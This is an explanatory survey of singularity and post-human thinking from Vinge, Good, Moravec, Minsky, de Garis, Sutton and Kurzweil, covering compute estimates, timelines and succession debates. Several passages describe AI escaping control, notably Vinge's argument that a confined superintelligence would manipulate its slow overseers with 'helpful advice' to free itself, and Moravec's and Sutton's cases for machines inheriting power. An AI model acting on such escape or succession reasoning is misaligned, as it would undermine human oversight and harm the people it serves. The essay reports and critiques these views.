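# Post-human scenarios after Vinge: Kurzweil, Moravec, Yudkowsky, Hanson and their critics

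## What Vinge claimed in 1993

Writers use the term "technological singularity" for a hypothetical point at which either greater-than-human intelligence appears or technology starts to accelerate itself, and history as people know it ends. The post-human era is the time after that point, when the leading minds are no longer unmodified humans. Much of the modern discussion goes back to Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American science-fiction novelist who also taught mathematics and computer science. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, he was a professor at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full-time.

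Vinge first published the idea of a technological singularity in January 1983, in an *Omni* opinion piece called "First Word". He calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, and Singularity Weblog's *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* credits it with the first use of the term in its current technological sense. He presented the full argument in March 1993, at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

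### What he took from von Neumann and Good

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/*x* does at zero. Ulam (1958) applied the word to history in one sentence of *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a long obituary of the mathematician and computing pioneer. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue in the form we know. Ulam does not date the conversation or say which of them used the word, though Vinge and most later writers attribute it to von Neumann. Vinge noted that the remark seems to concern ordinary technical progress. For him, "superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it people would only get more technical riches than they could absorb.

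The mechanism came from the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which Vinge dates to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

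What Good described is now usually called superintelligence, a mind that far surpasses the best humans in practically every intellectual task. The stage before it is human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across most intellectual work. Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Vinge kept Good's mechanism but not his optimism, writing that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

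### The argument in steps

Vinge began with four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The connection between computer and user becomes so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

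Vinge grouped the work on networks and interfaces under intelligence amplification, a term that now covers any attempt to raise human intelligence through computers, networks, implants or biology instead of building a separate mind. He thought it was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get the top mark on any written intelligence test. He proposed that chess tournaments admit teams of humans and computers, and he also considered direct links to the brain. He thought a link of 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims, and that plugging into the optic nerve might give a million bits per second, but only with a huge web of electrodes in exactly the right places. He saw the Internet progressing faster than anything else on his list.

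Vinge saw the existence of several routes as a further reason for confidence, but this holds only if the routes can fail separately. He said that the first three depend in large part on better computer hardware. In notes from 2003, included in his *Technological Singularity* (2013), he added that the biological route depends on it indirectly. A stall in hardware would therefore hurt all four routes.

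In 1993 progress in computer hardware showed no sign of stalling. Computing power had grown exponentially for decades, doubling at a roughly fixed interval. The best-known version of this pattern is Moore's law, the engineer Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or every eighteen months in the form many people quoted in the 1990s. Over thirty years, doubling every two years multiplies the starting figure by about 33,000, while doubling every eighteen months multiplies it by about a million.

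Vinge based his date on this trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing "in thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He still found this reasonable in the 2003 notes. Most participants in an August 1992 workshop had accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, a range close to Vinge's. But Vinge also expected many false starts in the software, so he thought a machine would probably wake up only on hardware substantially more powerful than a brain. This fits badly with a latest date of 2030, because at the slow end of Moravec's range the hardware would not even match the brain until 2032.

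Vinge observed that animals make inventions too, but often no faster than natural selection can work, because each experiment has to happen in the world. Humans can run a "what if" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. A mind that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would outpace humans by a comparable margin, and Vinge saw no reason why it would not create still more intelligent minds, on a still shorter time scale. This is Good's loop with an evolutionary analogy added. Neither man estimated how much each generation would improve on the one before, though the speed of the whole process depends on it.

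Vinge thought nobody could prevent the Singularity. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, he argued, so a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first. Progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. This is plausible when there are many competitors and each small advance benefits whoever makes it. It is less obviously true when only a few builders can afford the work and can watch one another, a case Vinge does not discuss. He did think people could have some influence over how the Singularity starts. He compared this to small events triggering large avalanches, although nobody may know beforehand which nudge is the right one.

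Vinge called the arrival of superhuman intelligence a singularity because, he held, beyond it "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Part of his evidence came from writers of hard science fiction, his own profession, who try to work out in detail what technology may do. They had begun to feel an "opaque wall" across the future. They had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their extrapolations led to it in the near future. Vinge called his claim "very narrow" in an interview with the writer Kevin Kelly, quoted by Elon University: if people ever make machines as smart as humans, smarter ones will follow soon, and what happens after that is completely unknowable.

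In 1993 Vinge was vague about how long the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, later called takeoff, would take. He expected it to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and thought the event that set it off might surprise even the researchers involved, who had only been "tweaking some parameters". In the 2003 notes he called a takeoff hard if the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, and soft if it takes decades, perhaps more than a century. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* described a hard takeoff as taking perhaps less than 100 hours, without obvious precursors, and a soft one as taking years. Usage has since loosened further, and LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* counts anything from minutes to months as hard. The distinction mattered to Vinge because people can plan for a soft takeoff and experiment along the way. The worst case he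 could think of was a hard takeoff at the end of an arms race, in which two states pursue superhuman power and give up all human control and judgement in the last few hours.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology, agreed that superhuman machines were coming but proposed to confine them so that people could safely examine their results. Vinge replied by asking readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over a period of years, the prisoner would find some "helpful advice" that happened to set them free, and ten of the prisoner's years would be about five minutes for the masters. The alternative is to build rules into the machine's mind, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less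 able than an unrestricted rival, and that competition would favour the more dangerous model.

The prisoner in the house has only what Vinge called weak superhumanity, which is an ordinary mind running faster. Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind, and he thought the difference was profound. A dog's mind run at very high speed might live through a thousand years of a dog's life without reaching any human insight.

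The clearest example of the weak kind is an emulation, or upload, which is a working software copy of a particular human brain. Vinge did not include it among his four routes in 1993, but he discussed it in September 1998 on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) preserve fifteen posts from that debate. Vinge granted that uploading gets around most people's arguments that machine intelligence is impossible, but he said that in its most conservative form it only makes the mind run faster. In his view, the outside world would see a form of superhumanity, but the uploads would not become much greater within themselves.

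Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind. He thought the strong kind was a better guide to what would follow. He expected strongly superhuman entities to communicate at variable bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing, and to copy and merge pieces of themselves. Such an entity's self could grow or shrink to suit the problem.

Vinge considered physical extinction possible, but not necessarily the scariest outcome. He compared the ways post-humans might treat people to the many ways humans treat animals. He thought a post-human world would still use minds of about human ability to control devices or serve as components of larger minds. Some of these might only process signals. Others might be very like people, but with a single-minded dedication that would put them in a mental hospital today. Though none would be flesh and blood, these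 minds might be the closest thing left to human beings.

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would prove to be the safe route to superhuman intelligence, but he concluded that he could not say it was. He wrote that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite", and that humans carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness, so a mind built from scratch might even be kinder. Even the best case, in which humans became their own successors and lived indefinitely, did not reassure him. After a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop, and a mind that did grow might have little fellow-feeling left for the person it once was.

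### How it might fail to happen

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", but he took seriously the possibility that it could not. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had both argued, on different grounds, that no computer could have a mind merely by running a program. If either was right, the Singularity could not come from machine minds. Participants at the 1992 workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation had also disagreed about how far computers were from matching the brain's computing power. One minority put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

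A shortfall of ten orders of magnitude would not by itself rule out the singularity. Closing it would take about 33 doublings, or some 66 years at one doubling every two years. For the singularity never to happen, the doubling would have to stop, and Vinge described how it might. Each generation of chips is more complex to design than the last. If engineers could not automate that work, it would become too complex for them, and performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), the version for the *Whole Earth Review*, states the cause most plainly as "our inability to automate the design work" that further improvements need. The world would have very powerful hardware but no way to improve it further. Good's intelligence explosion would never happen, because it requires machines to take over the design of machines. People would probably see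 the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

Ten years later, Vinge decided that this passage had missed the strongest objection. Even with enough raw hardware, people might be unable to organise the parts into anything that behaves in a superhuman way. Software projects would get larger until engineers could no longer manage them. He summed this up in a half-joking law that the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system (*E*) grows in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware (*H*), or *E* = *k* log *H*, where *k* is a constant. Every doubling of *H* then adds the same amount to *E*, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear gains in what computers can do, and there would be no runaway growth.

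### The ranking of September 1998

Vinge was already taking the software problem seriously by 1998, when he ranked the outcomes for the Extropians list while calling any bet "really foolish now". Finney and colleagues record that he ranked a very hard takeoff with "fine-grained distribution" first, meaning intelligence that emerges across large numbers of small networked processes. His second was no singularity at all, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's name for humanity and its technology growing together into one global organism. Vinge expected Metaman to be a very gentle takeoff.

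Vinge attached no probabilities, so the list shows which possibilities he thought more likely, but not by how much. Although he is the person most closely associated with the singularity, he thought it more likely that it would fail to arrive than that it would come by the route he had called much easier five years earlier.

In the same post Vinge reduced his thesis to two statements: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that the progress that follows it would be qualitatively less understandable than past advances. Other members of the list disputed the second statement. Vinge said the form of the post-human environment was "not at all specified or restricted". Robin Hanson, an economist who had tried to centre the debate on Vinge's version, then gave up. He wrote that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes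 will come when superhumans do, and that Vinge would not elaborate on or defend his dramatic opinions about timing and speed.

This is a fair comment on the post, though the 1993 paper had at least given grounds for its date. Neither text settles what would drive the change, since Vinge treated machines, networks, implants and biology all as possible routes. Humanity's successors might be enhanced humans, something people had built from scratch, or merged minds for which the question of who succeeds whom hardly makes sense. The change could take anywhere from a few hundred hours to more than a century.

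## Moravec's robots as humanity's heirs

Five years before Vinge's paper, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that robots would match people within about forty years and later replace them. He urged readers to think of these machines as their offspring. A short version of his argument, *The Universal Robot*, appeared in the same NASA proceedings as Vinge's paper, and he updated the forecast in a 1998 paper and in the book *Robot* (1999). Unlike Vinge, Moravec said what humanity's successors would be, and he estimated how much computing power each stage of their development would need.

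Moravec's interest in computing power came from building robots that see. In 1978 he was finishing a thesis on a camera-guided robot at Stanford's AI laboratory, whose founder, John McCarthy, held that existing computers lacked only the right programs. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, recalled that computer vision convinced him otherwise, because each glimpse through a robot's camera contains a million points. In the early 1970s programs could already prove theorems about as well as college freshmen, while the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He attributed this gap to evolution. Our ancestors had been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old and people are not very good at it, so machines had caught up only in reasoning.

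### From the retina to the whole brain

To find out how far machines had to go, Moravec needed a piece of nervous tissue whose job a computer could already do. He chose the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, which detects edges and motion before passing signals to the brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, made the comparison in three steps, counting in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second:

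- The retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. A million points take 100 million instructions, and ten images a second take a billion, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

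The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the weakest. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, so its volume is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres and the brain is at least 30,000 times as large. His ratio of 100,000 requires a retina about a third of that maximum volume. The difference matters little when computing power doubles every year or two. The more important question is whether a cubic millimetre of retina does as much work as a cubic millimetre of cortex.

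Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who commented on the paper alongside Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, doubted that the retina is representative of the whole brain, because the retina is flat and highly optimised while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He preferred to compare numbers of neurons, and the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. Sandberg wrote that Moravec's figure might therefore be too small, but a smaller ratio gives a smaller answer, between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. His other method gave 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's estimate. For this he counted 100 million columns of cortical cells, joined by 100 trillion links that each carry about 100 spikes a second, and allowed one instruction per spike.

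Moravec replied that evolution can as easily choose two small neurons as one twice the size, so volume is the better guide. He also thought that counting spikes measures the brain's effort, not the result. He granted that the retina is atypical and might bias the estimate in either direction. In a later essay, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he called the extrapolation "risky". The estimates in this exchange run from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS, a range of about thirteen doublings.

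Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so matching Deep Blue at chess would take 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no independent measurement of that fraction, so the match adds little support for his estimate.

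Moravec's figure estimates the computing power needed for efficient programs that do the work of groups of about a thousand neurons, not for an emulation of the brain. Spread over 100 billion neurons, it allows each one 1,000 instructions a second, which he accepted is probably too few to simulate a real neuron.

### Reading off the year

The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, but Moravec doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. Humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. The question was therefore when $1,000 would buy 100 million MIPS.

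Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, put personal computers costing a few thousand dollars at just over 100 MIPS in 1997. They had to improve about a millionfold, which takes twenty doublings. Computing power had doubled every two years until the 1970s, every eighteen months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. Starting from 1997, twenty doublings would take until 2037 at the first rate, 2027 at the second and 2017 at the third. Moravec's estimate of the 2020s allowed for some slowing, but not for a return to doubling every two years.

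Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, traced how his figures had changed since he first wrote them up.

| Written | Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | Machine and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations in the brain and in circuits | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, in about ten years, given an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| 1988 | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10 trillion | A $10 million supercomputer before 2010, a $1,000 computer by 2030 |
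| 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer before 2030 |

Moravec's estimate of the computing power required rose tenfold between 1988 and 1998 because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal neurons, so the brain is a bigger multiple of the retina by volume than by neuron count. A tenfold increase takes a little over three doublings, or three to seven years. But computer prices had fallen faster over that decade than Moravec had assumed, so the two corrections roughly cancelled and the date for the cheap machine hardly moved.

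Moravec gave up his early date for human-level AI. The years 2010 and 2030 both come from his 1988 book and refer to machines at different prices, though some readers have taken 2010 as his original forecast and 2030 as a postponement. His hopes for an expensive machine had been fading for years. In his 1978 article, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he still thought human equivalence possible within the next decade. By the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely to him, so his forecast came to depend on the price of ordinary computers.

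Suitable hardware alone does not make a human-level machine. Moravec expected robots to reason like humans in the 2030s, and in 1998 he expected machines to match the last human skills within another half century. He pictured human abilities as a landscape slowly flooded by rising water. Arithmetic, in the lowlands, had been under water for a long time. The flood had reached chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and the peaks were movement, hand-eye coordination and dealing with other people.

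### Four generations of robots

*The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) proposed that robotics should repeat the evolution of animal minds, one decade at a time. Moravec did not think anyone would write a human-level program in one go. Under his proposal, each generation of robots would be useful enough to sell, and the sales would pay for the next.

The first generation, from 2000 to 2010, would have 1,000 MIPS and the abilities of a reptile. It could find its way around a building and handle most objects, but it would follow its programs rigidly. Moravec imagined such a robot banging its elbow while chopping beef in a kitchen. The owner would have to move the robot or ask the manufacturer for a fix.

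The second generation of robots would run at 30,000 MIPS, comparable to a small mammal, and would learn from experience. For each step, the robot's program would list several alternatives, such as chopping with the left hand or the right, each with a weight that sets how likely the robot is to use it. A "pain" routine would lower the weight of an action that led to a collision, and a "pleasure" routine would raise the weight of one that succeeded. A robot that kept hitting things while chopping with one hand would eventually switch to the other.

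Moravec's third-generation robots, due in the 2020s, would make their mistakes in simulation. With a million MIPS, about the level of a monkey, such a robot could model a kitchen and rehearse a meal many times before cooking it. The fourth generation would add a program that reasoned about the simulated world. People could then give robots instructions as general as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot", and from the 2030s robots would design their own successors. This is Good's loop, though in Moravec's account decades of commercial products lead up to it.

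In his 1993 timetable, Moravec gives fourth-generation robots 3 million MIPS. That is less than a third of what he says a brain requires in the same essay, and a thirtieth of the estimate he adopted five years later. By the later estimate, these robots of the 2030s would need another five doublings of computing power to match a brain.

### Retirement on Earth, competition in space

Once robots can do every job, most people have no wages. Moravec thought almost everyone might then work at amusing other people, but this work depends on customers who earn money in farming and manufacturing, and robots in those industries would not spend any. In the extreme case, warehouses would fill with goods that nobody could afford. Robot owners would still make profits and could pay for services, much as feudal landowners did, but Moravec doubted the majority would tolerate a hereditary class of non-working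 capitalists. He expected voters to solve the problem by taxing robot companies and paying out the proceeds as a pension, with a retirement age that gradually falls towards birth. He also considered an earlier proposal by James Albus, an automation expert in the US government, to give every citizen stock in trusts that own automated industries.

Moravec thought people would adapt easily to living off the work of robots. He believed that hunter-gatherers had often lived well on an afternoon's work, and he pointed to the Gulf oil states, where foreign labourers do the work that robots would do. Robots would have no vote, and engineers could build them to enjoy their servitude. Companies run by machines would have corporate law built into their software, as an elaborate version of Asimov's laws of robotics, and the law-abiding companies would jointly suppress any that went wrong.

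Joint enforcement partly answers Vinge's worry that competition would favour the machines with the fewest restrictions. It could work as long as the obedient companies were stronger than the outlaws and voters kept the laws up to date. But those voters are also the companies' customers, and Moravec expected companies to build ever more accurate models of human psychology and to manipulate their customers "like adults redirecting toddlers".

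In Moravec's scenario, people who wanted to enhance themselves beyond broad human limits would have to leave Earth and give up their legal standing as humans. In return, they would receive a severance payment large enough to set up a home in space, where they would meet company divisions that had outlived their parent firms. Moravec called both groups "Exes". With no human voters to direct them, Exes would redesign themselves as they liked, compete for matter and energy, and sometimes absorb one another. An Ex that failed to keep up would probably be eaten, and a human who left Earth too late might be too.

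He expected this frontier to develop faster than Earth's economy, so the companies protecting Earth would fall further and further behind the threats they guarded against. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, Moravec accepted much of this. "Tame" superintelligences could support people "for a while", but the future belonged to the "wild" ones, whose colonising wave would eventually become a "Mind Fire" of almost pure thought spreading across the universe. The Futurist (1999) reported his suggestion that people might end up as pets or like animals in a nature preserve.

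### Why Moravec and Minsky welcomed it

Moravec was untroubled by the prospect of robots as humanity's heirs because he thought people inherit culture as well as biology. Besides the DNA they receive from their parents, they have a cultural heredity that passes from mind to mind through example, language, books and now machines. He argued that this cultural part already contained far more information and was changing much faster, and that fully intelligent robots would allow it to exist without the biological part. Such machines would have learned our skills and taken on our values, so he called them the children of our minds.

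Moravec therefore sees replacement as a form of inheritance. The machines would be "ourselves in more potent form" and humanity's best hope for a long future. He argues that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Anyone who would rather take part could have a surgeon replace their brain with a simulation, layer by layer.

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, reached a conclusion similar to Moravec's in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994), starting from the wish to live longer and think better. He expected medicine to replace worn-out parts of the body and people eventually to use nanotechnology to replace their brains entirely. Robots would inherit the Earth, he concluded, "but they will be our children". Many of Minsky's heirs would be former humans, whereas Moravec thought it would matter little in the long run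 whether humans were an intimate part of the new minds.

Both men wrote as though humanity would accept the idea. Hugo de Garis, who worked on artificial brains in Japan in the 1990s, expected a war over it. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he called machines with godlike abilities "artilects", short for "artificial intellects". He predicted a conflict between "Cosmists", who see building artilects as humanity's purpose, and "Terrans", who refuse to accept the risk of extinction. He leaned towards the Cosmists himself. He thought the Terrans would have to strike before the machines became too powerful to stop, and that a war fought with late twenty-first-century weapons could kill billions.

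De Garis's prediction exposes a gap in Moravec's politics. Moravec assumed that voters would agree to tax the robots, restrain them and send the ambitious into space. People who think their children's lives are at stake may not accept exile as a compromise, particularly if the exiles can come back stronger. Moravec did suggest that the companies might have to provide a planetary defence. But de Garis's war requires two organised camps and enough warning for one to act. If machines improve through a long series of useful products, as Moravec expected, there may never be an obvious moment to start fighting.

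### Whether the software would follow

Moravec's forecast depends on machines gaining abilities soon after the necessary computing power becomes available. As evidence, he pointed to the history of AI research. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers worked with about 1 MIPS throughout, because their budgets shrank as fast as the machines improved. From 1990 the power available to them doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive vehicles across the country.

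Hanson thought this evidence was selective. Chess, vision, speech and handwriting were fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed limited by processing speed. Those researchers had chosen problems limited by lack of knowledge, where faster computers would not necessarily help much. Hanson also asked whose computer determines the rate of progress. If it is the typical researcher's, then firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest should speed up progress.

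Moravec answered with a small model. A thousand researchers have 100 MIPS each, computing power doubles every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, so they succeed in year 20. If half of them lose their jobs and the others get computers twice as powerful, the hardware is ready in year 19. Ten researchers with supercomputers would have it by year 14, but Moravec did not believe that ten people could complete enough trial and error by then. This concedes a good deal to Hanson, since it makes the number of experiments a requirement separate from machine speed. Hanson replied that a complete model would have to say how many trials are needed and what each one costs.

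Moravec had only a rough upper limit on the number of trials. Evolution produced human intelligence in no more than about 10<sup>18</sup> survival experiments, including failures, and he thought engineers had already repeated much of that work and could copy some of the answers from biology. The physicist Włodzisław Duch objected that the right structure was as necessary as speed. He cited the Fifth Generation, an earlier AI project that promised enormous numbers of logical inferences per second but achieved little. Moravec responded by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence, since its brain is only a thousand times smaller than ours, while computers had been short by a factor of a hundred million.

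Moravec's comparison is a good reason not to read much into the failures of AI before 1990, because no program could have succeeded on those machines. But it gives no estimate of how long it takes to find the right program once the machines are fast enough.

The amount of knowledge required is also uncertain. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections, or 100 million megabytes in total. Minsky cited the psychologist Thomas Landauer's finding that people retain about two bits a second. A person learning at that rate for twelve hours a day would retain about 3 billion bits in a hundred years, which would fit on a compact disc. Landauer's figure leaves out whatever the brain has from birth, but if it is roughly right, the amount of knowledge required may be fairly small, and the difficulty lies in finding it.

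### Whether children may replace their parents

Calling machines our children might explain why we would be proud of them, but it does not show that we should be content to disappear. Parents accept that their children will outlive them because they cannot avoid ageing, but they do not usually agree to die sooner so that their children can inherit. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, found the idea of machines replacing people so repugnant that he compared Moravec's *Mind Children* to *Mein Kampf*.

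Moravec would reply that people get a comfortable retirement first and that the machines carry on what is best in people. The second claim depends on the machines keeping our values, but Moravec expected the laws built into companies to lose significance in space, where selection would decide which principles survive. He hoped the Exes would stay decent because a good reputation is valuable when everyone lives for a very long time. That gives them a reason to treat one another fairly, but less reason to be kind to humans, who would have almost nothing to offer in trade.

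The AI industry still uses the phrase "mind children". The Guardian's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told guests they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically. He expected people to upload themselves instead, which is closer to Minsky's version than to Moravec's.

The most prominent scientist now defending succession is Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error, guided by rewards. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that control will inevitably pass to AIs or to augmented humans. His reasons were that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will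 gain resources and power. He saw this as a great transition in the history of the universe, from things that replicate to things that are designed, and said it was up to us whether to regard AIs as our offspring and take pride in them.

Patel accepted the four steps but was not reassured. He pointed out that Nazis were human too, and that we would worry about handing power to the next generation if we expected them to be Nazis. He added that parents who leave their children free to choose their own lives still try to give them good values. Sutton doubted that people could agree on universal values, and preferred to ask that change be voluntary. This demand is more modest than Moravec's call to bow out, but it is hard to reconcile with Sutton's own first step, because without anyone to speak for humanity, nobody can consent to the succession on its behalf.

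It is also unclear which machines would qualify as heirs. Sutton does not think that large language models, which power today's chatbots, are intelligent or have goals. Mowshowitz (2025), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, called this claim absurd and essentialist, because people deny that the models can do something even while watching them do it. On Sutton's view, the systems that companies are now building are not the offspring he wants us to be proud of. But they may already have goals of their own if Mowshowitz is right, which would make Patel's question about their values urgent.

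## Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on speech recognition and electronic pianos, relied on many of the same computing trends as Moravec and reached similar dates. But he expects people to merge with machines rather than be succeeded by robots. In his scenario, people add machine intelligence to their own brains until the biological part is only a tiny share of the mind.

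In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period when technological change is so fast, and its effects so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. He saw it as the culmination of a merger between human thinking and technology. Vinge had called whatever follows the singularity unknowable, but Kurzweil found it "difficult, although not impossible" to look past that point, and he was confident that the intelligence beyond it would still belong to human civilisation.

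Kurzweil began studying technology trends in the 1970s for business reasons. He decided that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, so an inventor should design for the components and markets that will exist when the product is ready. By the 1990s he had developed his forecasts into a general theory of progress.

### From S-curves to exponential growth

Kurzweil argued that technological evolution speeds up exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. He called this the law of accelerating returns. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2005 they were using computers to work out many details of the next design. Kurzweil also described a second feedback loop, in which a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more research money, so the rate of exponential growth itself increases.

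No single technology improves forever. Progress is slow at first, then speeds up, then levels off, in an S-shaped curve. Kurzweil argued that a new technology takes over as the old one approaches its limit. For example, in the 1950s engineers shrank the vacuum tubes in computers until they could make them no smaller. By then transistors were already being sold in portable radios, and from about 1960 they replaced the tubes.

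To test the idea, Kurzweil plotted the price-performance (the amount of computation a fixed sum of money buys) of 49 computing machines from across the twentieth century. The machines belonged to five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, the only one Moore's law covers. Price-performance doubled every three years at the start of the century, every two years in the middle and about every year by 2005.

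A doubling time of one year is at the fast end of Kurzweil's data. The number of transistors in Intel's processors doubled every two years, processor speed every 1.8 years and memory per dollar every 1.5 years. He also compared a computer he used as a student in 1967 with his personal computer of 2004, and found that speed per dollar doubled every eighteen and a half months. He argued that better software and much larger memories shorten the doubling time. Over twenty years, doubling every year multiplies the starting figure by a million, while doubling every eighteen and a half months multiplies it by about 8,000.

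A series of S-curves grows exponentially as a whole only if each new technology arrives on time and raises the limit on performance by about as much as the last one did. Computing had moved to a new technology four times by 2005, which is a good record but a small sample. Kurzweil expected integrated circuits, the fifth technology, to reach their limit before 2020 and three-dimensional molecular computing to replace them. In 2026 computers still run on silicon integrated circuits, which have lasted longer than he forecast.

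Kurzweil accepted that exponential growth must eventually stop, as it does for a rabbit population on a new continent. But he calculated that the laws of physics would allow a kilogram of matter to perform about 10<sup>42</sup> calculations per second without producing much heat. A personal computer in 2005 managed about 10<sup>9</sup>, which leaves room for some 110 doublings. This is a good answer to the claim that physical limits will soon stop the growth of computing power, though engineers may run out of affordable methods long before they reach those limits.

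Kurzweil's best example of how intuition misleads people comes from genetics. He recalled that in 1990 biochemists had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and that many doubted anyone could read all of it in fifteen years. But a rate that doubles every year grows about 8,000-fold in thirteen years, and the project finished on time.

For technology as a whole, Kurzweil used a slower rate, estimating that the pace at which major new methods arrive and spread doubles every ten years. On this basis, Kurzweil (2001) predicted in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the then-current rate. The total is roughly 20,000 if each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, and about 15,000 if the rate rises smoothly. The bigger problem is that a "year of progress", unlike calculations per dollar,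 has no agreed measure.

### Matching the brain

To predict when computers would match a brain, Kurzweil combined several estimates of the computing power needed to do the brain's work. Moravec's comparison with the retina gave about 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second. The neuroscientist Lloyd Watts had written software that locates sounds as well as people do. It needed 10<sup>11</sup> calculations per second to do the work of at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, which also implies about 10<sup>14</sup> for the whole brain. A simulation of part of the cerebellum, a region that helps to coordinate movement, suggested 10<sup>15</sup>. Kurzweil adopted 10<sup>16</sup> to be cautious. He thought uploading a particular person might take 10<sup>19</sup>, because it could require modelling what happens inside each neuron.

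Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second by 2025, or by about 2020 using specialised chips and idle capacity on other people's computers. He expected the software to take about a decade longer. He thought most of the necessary methods would come from studying the brain, because the resolution of brain scanning was also improving exponentially. Within two decades, he predicted, researchers would have detailed models of all several hundred regions of the brain.

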